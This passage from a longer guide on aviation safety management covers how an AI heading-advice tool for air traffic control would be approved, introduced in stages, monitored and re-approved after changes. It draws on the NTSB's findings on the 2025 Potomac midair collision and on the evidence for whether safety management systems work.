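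Larger risks usually need approval from someone more senior. In US defence programmes, the programme manager can accept low and medium risks, the programme executive officer accepts serious risks, and the service's acquisition executive accepts high risks. *MIL-STD-882E* also requires a user representative to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. After the Nimrod review, the UK military made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally accountable for risks to life in the operations they control.

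The person who approves the change should sign to accept both the known risks and the doubts about the evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, includes both in judging whether a risk is acceptable. For the heading tool, the head of operations would accept that a wrong heading might reach an aircraft once in 1,500 hours, and that this figure is based on 12 controllers in a simulator.

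### What a conditional approval contains

Approval can be conditional. The European regulation lets a regulator approve an argument with conditions, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* includes a procedure for attaching caveats to a safety case and later removing them. Each condition should deal with a particular gap in the evidence.

| Gap in the evidence | Condition | Evidence that would lift it |
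|---|---|---|
| The test data contain no thunderstorms | Switch the tool off when storms are forecast | Good results on recorded storm days and in a simulator trial |
| Only 12 controllers took part in the trial | Limit the sector to 12 aircraft while the tool is on | No failures among 17 more controllers, which would put the failure rate below one in ten |
| Nobody has tested whether the collision warning is independent | Do not use the tool | A test in which engineers stop one radar feed and the other continues |

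If a gap undermines the whole argument, as the untested radar feed does, the only safe condition amounts to a refusal.

The approval should also specify the software version, the sector and the controllers it covers. It should list the data the centre must collect, the events that require the centre to switch the tool off, and the person who may change the conditions. An expiry date is useful because people get used to temporary arrangements. On that date, the centre switches the tool off unless somebody has reviewed the new evidence and signed the approval again.

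## Entering service, monitoring and later changes

Before approval, the centre tested its heading tool on recorded traffic and with a dozen controllers in a simulator. The centre can find out what those tests missed only by using the tool with live traffic, so it should introduce the tool in stages, each small enough that staff can spot a problem and switch the tool off.

### Four stages

The figures in this plan are invented. The team should write down the conditions before each stage starts, and someone other than the project manager should decide whether the tool has met them.

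| Stage | Question | Condition for moving on | Condition for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shadow operation:** the tool runs on live data, and controllers do not act on its output | Are the headings right with today's traffic and real delays in the data? | 30,000 headings with none wrong, or 47,000 with one | A wrong heading that nobody can explain |
| **Selected crews:** 12 controllers use the tool while a colleague watches the same traffic without it | Do controllers use it as they did in the simulator? | 700 hours in which controllers stop every wrong heading | A wrong heading reaches a pilot |
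| **Limited traffic:** more controllers use it, with at most 12 aircraft and no storms | Does it work for the whole staff on every shift? | Three months within limits; 17 more controllers pass the simulator test | An indicator reaches its withdrawal limit |
| **Full use:** up to 18 aircraft | Does it stay safe as traffic, staff and equipment change? | None; monitoring continues | As above, or a change that nobody assessed |

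Shadow operation comes before final approval because the safety case uses its results. At 30 headings an hour, 30,000 headings take 1,000 hours, or about nine weeks in a sector that opens for 16 hours a day. If none is wrong, the zero-failure rule supports an error rate below one in 10,000. But nine weeks in spring would not test the tool in winter winds. The aircraft also follow the controller's instructions, so analysts have to simulate what the tool's headings would have done.

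The second stage is good for finding unexpected problems, but it cannot confirm how reliably controllers catch errors. If a wrong heading appears about once in 333 hours, 700 hours will contain about two, which is too few to tell. Nobody can safely plant wrong headings in live traffic, so the centre has to keep testing how reliably controllers catch them in the simulator.

### Practice without the aid

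Before controllers first use the tool, they should experience its typical failures in a simulator, including a frozen display and an out-of-date position. They also need regular practice without the tool, especially at spotting conflicts, which may be the first skill to fade.

Each controller might work one session a month with the tool off, in the simulator or in light traffic. The centre can then check whether she spots conflicts as early as she did before it introduced the tool. New recruits have no earlier results for comparison, which is a reason to qualify them without the tool first.

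Suppose that, even after practice, a controller can handle 18 aircraft with the tool and 14 without it. If the tool fails at the evening peak, the centre must move four aircraft elsewhere or split the sector between two controllers. A drill should measure how long either takes.

### What to monitor

| Indicator | What a change may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the design domain | Traffic, weather or equipment has changed | The software detects only the conditions that someone listed |
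| Advice rejected | The advice is worse, or controllers trust it less | A fall may mean that controllers have stopped checking |
| Advice accepted but wrong | Errors are getting past the crew | A later recalculation may use the same faulty radar data |
| Alerts per hour | Conflicts are more common, or the alert is too sensitive | A low rate may mean that the alert cannot sound where the danger is |
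| Fallback use | A data feed or the model is failing | Controllers may switch the tool off without recording it |
| Near misses | The operation has come close to an accident | They are rare, and people do not report them all |

The team should read these indicators together. If rejections fall from 6 to 2 per cent, the tool may have improved or the controllers may have become less careful. If the controllers also accepted more wrong advice over the same months, that would suggest they had become less careful.

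Developers have to decide early what the equipment will record. Changing flight-critical software to record more data is expensive after certification, according to *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. Flight recorders capture the autopilot's mode, for example, but may not capture the button presses, so investigators cannot always tell whether the pilot or the automation changed the mode. The heading tool should record its inputs, its version, the heading it displayed and what the controller did next. The controller's response is harder to record because she speaks her instruction, so someone has to match the radio recording to the log.

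The National Academies also recommend monitoring the assumptions that designers relied on. For this tool, that includes the assumption that the collision warning has its own radar feed.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Suppose the tool normally blanks its heading about four times a week because an aircraft's position is too old, and a failing radar link doubles that to eight. Chance will sometimes produce eight in a normal week, or four in a week when the link is failing. If the events are independent, the Poisson distribution can be used to calculate how often a given alert threshold would raise a false alarm or miss the fault.

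| Alarm when the weekly count reaches | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice the doubling | Chance of missing it for four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 4% |
| 10 | 2.4 years | 3.5 weeks | 26% |
| 12 | 21 years | 8.9 weeks | 62% |

A threshold of 12 almost never causes a false alarm, but the fault would usually last more than a month before anyone noticed. With a threshold of eight, staff would notice it quickly but would also get two or three false alarms a year. The centre could use both thresholds. At eight, an engineer would check the radar link, which takes an hour, and at 12 the centre would withdraw the tool until someone found the cause.

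The threshold needs revising when traffic changes. If 25 per cent more traffic raises the normal count to five, a threshold of eight gives a false alarm every seven or eight weeks. Adding indicators also makes false alarms more frequent. Six independent indicators, each with a false alarm every 20 weeks, would together produce one about every four weeks.

For near misses, the centre should investigate each one, because waiting for a statistically clear increase could mean waiting for an accident.

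An alarm of this kind detects a change from the past, so it will not sound if the operation has always been dangerous. The centre therefore also needs fixed limits from its hazard analysis.

### Warning data before the 2025 Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The airliner was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was on a published route that crossed beneath that approach. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter flying at 200 feet over the eastern riverbank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glidepath.

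Investigators reviewed data on 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In 15,214 cases, an aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of those cases, the two aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

There were other warnings too.

| Warning | What people did with it |
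|---|---|
| Radar data showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of route near the collision exceeded the altitude limit at least once in 13 months | The FAA did not use the data to track this |
| An automatic system produced 874 risk reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025 | FAA reviewers classified none as a near mid-air collision |
| Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between February 2020 and October 2024 | Neither the airline nor the FAA identified a heightened collision risk |
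| After a near miss in 2013, local controllers proposed moving or removing the route, and later proposed marking danger areas on the chart | The FAA did not move the route, and rejected the markings because its charts used "hotspots" only for ground movement |

The count of 15,214 includes encounters in which a pilot could see the other aircraft and had agreed to stay clear of it, which the rules allowed. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) adds that early and later estimates of close encounters conflicted, and that no standard definition of one existed. Without a definition, it was difficult to compare Washington with other airports. But the 85 closest encounters, about two a month, were hard to dismiss as normal traffic.

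Between February 2020 and February 2025, the collision avoidance equipment in airliners issued advice to climb or descend on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. This lower rate was reassuring, but it did not cover the place where the helicopter route and the approach came closest. To avoid nuisance alerts, the equipment does not issue that advice below 900 feet during descent.

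An alarm based on the airport's history might also have failed, because an average of 390 encounters a month would have counted as normal. Checking the charts alone against a fixed minimum vertical separation could have revealed the problem.

### What investigators found about the FAA's SMS

The FAA's air traffic organisation had an established SMS with all four standard components. The NTSB concluded that the organisation had several opportunities to identify the collision risk, but failed to recognise and reduce it through its data analysis, safety assurance and risk assessment. Reviewers of the automatic reports mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Some staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and controllers received no formal SMS training.

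The FAA also failed to coordinate effectively with the other organisations using the airspace. Its rules for handling local hazards did not require it to involve them. PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner, had an SMS but could not see the radar-based counts of close encounters. The Army had no flight-data monitoring for its helicopters and did not know how often they exceeded the altitude limit.

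The NTSB's probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review the data and act on recommendations. It also cited the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear by sight, the tower team's workload and the Army's failure to warn pilots about altimeter errors. A better SMS might have removed the route, but other changes could also have prevented the accident.

The board recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify the operators involved.

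### Traffic alerts in the cockpit

About 20 seconds before the collision, the airliner's equipment announced "Traffic, traffic". The alert did not give the helicopter's position, and the airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on it alone. The pilots were busy flying a turning approach close to the ground.

Aircraft in busy US airspace generally have to broadcast their position through ADS-B Out. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and can show the crew nearby traffic. In the NTSB's simulations, an alert based on ADS-B In would have given the airliner's crew the helicopter's direction, distance and relative height 59 seconds before the collision. A tablet in the helicopter could have produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but its sound did not reach the crew's helmets and they were probably not looking at it. The system works best when every aircraft broadcasts, and the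 helicopter was not broadcasting.

In its letter to the FAA, NTSB (2026) recommended that all aircraft required to have ADS-B Out also carry ADS-B In, with a cockpit traffic display and audible alerts. It also asked the FAA to study whether newer collision avoidance equipment could give climb and descend advice at lower altitudes. In a simulation of the accident, allowing that advice down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90 per cent. But that result comes from one encounter, and the FAA would still need to find out how many unnecessary alerts the change would cause on ordinary approaches.

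By September 2026 the FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the NTSB rejected 11 of the agency's 33 responses. On 7 December, congressional negotiators agreed on a bill that would require the equipment. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) gives the deadline as 2031. The bill would also set up an expert panel to evaluate the FAA's safety management system, according to *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

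### Responding while the operation is under way

Safety data often arrive too late to help anyone on duty. PSA told investigators that shared industry data took three to six months to reach it. NASA has proposed an "in-time" aviation safety management system, which would monitor operations, assess the risk and start a response before the danger develops further. The response might have to come within seconds, hours or days, depending on the hazard.

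An in-time system might have prompted the supervisor in the Washington tower to divide the work. One controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes after dark, with traffic increasing, a helicopter on the route and an airliner using runway 33. The supervisor had staff available to share the work but no tool for judging the combined risk. The NTSB recommended a simpler version of such a system, a risk assessment tool for supervisors.

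Such a system can also look for patterns that nobody defined in advance. The National Academies describe a NASA algorithm from 2008 that learned the normal order of pilots' button presses from thousands of flights. It flagged a flight on which a pilot had pressed the autopilot switch repeatedly at 16 minutes, four minutes and one minute before landing. An expert confirmed that the pilot had been confused about the autopilot's mode. The algorithm found this after the flight. Detecting such patterns during a flight is harder because a false alarm could distract the pilot at a bad moment. A prompt that changes what a supervisor or pilot does is itself a decision aid and needs its own hazard analysis and trials.

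### Changes that reopen the approval

The centre approved one version of the tool for one operation. If either changes, the evidence affected by the change should be re-established, as in the Navy's re-entry control.

| Change | What it may invalidate | What the centre should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Error rates, and what controllers know about the tool's weaknesses | Tests on new data, shadow operation and a simulator trial |
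| New sensor | Timing, accuracy and the independence of the collision warning | Interface tests, failure tests and shadow operation |
| New procedure | Assumptions about who checks a heading and when | Hazard review and crew trial |
| More traffic | Workload, time to respond and alarm thresholds | Simulator trial at the new level, and the switch-off drill |
| Supplier's silent update | Every result tied to the old version | Withdraw the tool or restore the old version, then assess the new one |

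Procedures can change even when the equipment does not. In 2023 the Washington tower dropped a rule that supervisors must log when and why they combined the helicopter and aeroplane positions. The NTSB concluded that this made supervisors less likely to consider the risks of combining them. Dropping the rule also removed a record that safety staff could have used to see how often the positions were combined.

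Silent updates are most likely when the software runs on the supplier's computers. The contract should forbid them, but the centre also needs a way to detect them. It could run the same 200 recorded conflicts through the tool every night and compare the headings with the approved results. If an update changes one heading in 100, this check has about an 87 per cent chance of finding a difference on the first night. The check suits software that always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model may vary its wording between runs, so the centre would have to compare the meaning of its answers.

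### Planned model updates

Requiring a full new approval for each retrained model might discourage developers from correcting known errors. US law has offered an alternative for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan go through the usual process.

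In Europe, an air traffic provider would have to notify its regulator of a retrained model. Because EASA does not accept models that keep learning in service, each update has to be a separate, fixed version that people can test.

A centre could still propose a plan like the FDA's, for example to retrain the heading model once a year on recent traffic while keeping the same inputs and structure. The plan would set the pass marks and require the centre to use new test data and keep the old version ready for use. Reusing test data is risky. If a developer tries ten unsatisfactory models and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one will pass is about 40 per cent.

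A lower error rate is also not enough. Suppose the old model gives ten wrong headings in 100,000 and the new one gives six, but five of those six occur in situations that the old model handled correctly. Controllers who have learned to check for the old model's errors may miss the new ones. The centre should therefore compare the two models' individual errors, tell controllers what has changed and repeat at least the first two stages of the introduction.

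### Safety across several organisations

The supplier may know about an update, the radar provider about a failing link and the neighbouring centre about a new route, without any of them knowing about the others' changes. The National Academies found that a regulator cannot ensure safety by examining only the main organisation, or by overseeing each organisation separately. The main organisation keeps the safety risk when it buys parts and labour from others, so it has to make sure that its suppliers' work fits its own safety processes, and the regulator has to check that it does.

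One example is ValuJet Flight 592, which crashed in Florida in 1996. A maintenance contractor delivered 144 expired oxygen generators without the proper safety caps, and airline workers took the labels to mean that the generators were empty. The generators started a fire in the hold. The NTSB blamed the contractor and the airline's supervision of it.

The National Academies also recommend that organisations record, at the time, what later users of a product will need to know. For the heading tool, the supplier should give the centre the assumptions behind its tests, so that the centre can recognise when one stops being true. This adds work for regulators, and the report suggests that the FAA's safety office may already struggle to oversee everything it is responsible for.

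### Do safety management systems reduce accidents?

The evidence is thin, partly because major accidents are rare. If airlines without an SMS had one serious accident per million flights and an SMS prevented a fifth of them, a study would need about 350 million flights in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Airlines worldwide make roughly 40 million flights a year. Even if an SMS prevented half of the accidents, the study would need about 50 million flights per group.

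Researchers therefore use other designs, each with its own weakness:

- **Before and after.** They compare accident rates before and after organisations adopt an SMS. As with the US Navy's submarine losses, other changes over the same years may explain the difference, and organisations that act after an unusually bad year would probably improve anyway.
- **With and without.** They compare organisations that have an SMS with others that do not. Early adopters may already have had more money and better managers.
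- **Reported incidents.** These are much more common than accidents, but a good SMS encourages people to report, so the count may rise as the operation becomes safer.
- **Surveys and maturity scores.** *Assessing and Advancing Safety Management in Aviation* offers a scale from A to E for topics such as management involvement and learning from incidents. It can find weak parts of an SMS, but a high score is not a measurement of accidents.

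Robson and colleagues published a systematic review of workplace safety management systems in *Safety Science* in 2007. Of 23 relevant articles, 13 met their minimum standard and only one was of high quality. The results were generally favourable, but they found too little evidence to recommend for or against such systems. Most of the studies covered workplace health and injuries, which such systems may affect differently from air accidents. In *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Thomas (2012) found studies linking well-run systems with better safety performance, but no agreement on which components mattered most.

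The Washington collision shows that an organisation can have all four components and still miss a serious risk, but it cannot settle the question because one accident is not enough to establish a rate. Members of the National Academies committee had a similar concern, because they knew of organisations that had met the FAA's criteria with no visible evidence that the SMS had led to any change. The committee suggests tracking how many reports staff file and how many changes follow, though there is no single right number for either. Very few reports may mean that staff are afraid to file them, and very few changes may mean that nobody acts on the reports.

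Regulators could produce better evidence the next time they extend SMS requirements to a new sector by choosing at random which organisations must comply first. Researchers could then compare those organisations with the ones still waiting. They would have to count something more common than accidents, and collect the data automatically so that a greater willingness to report did not distort the result.
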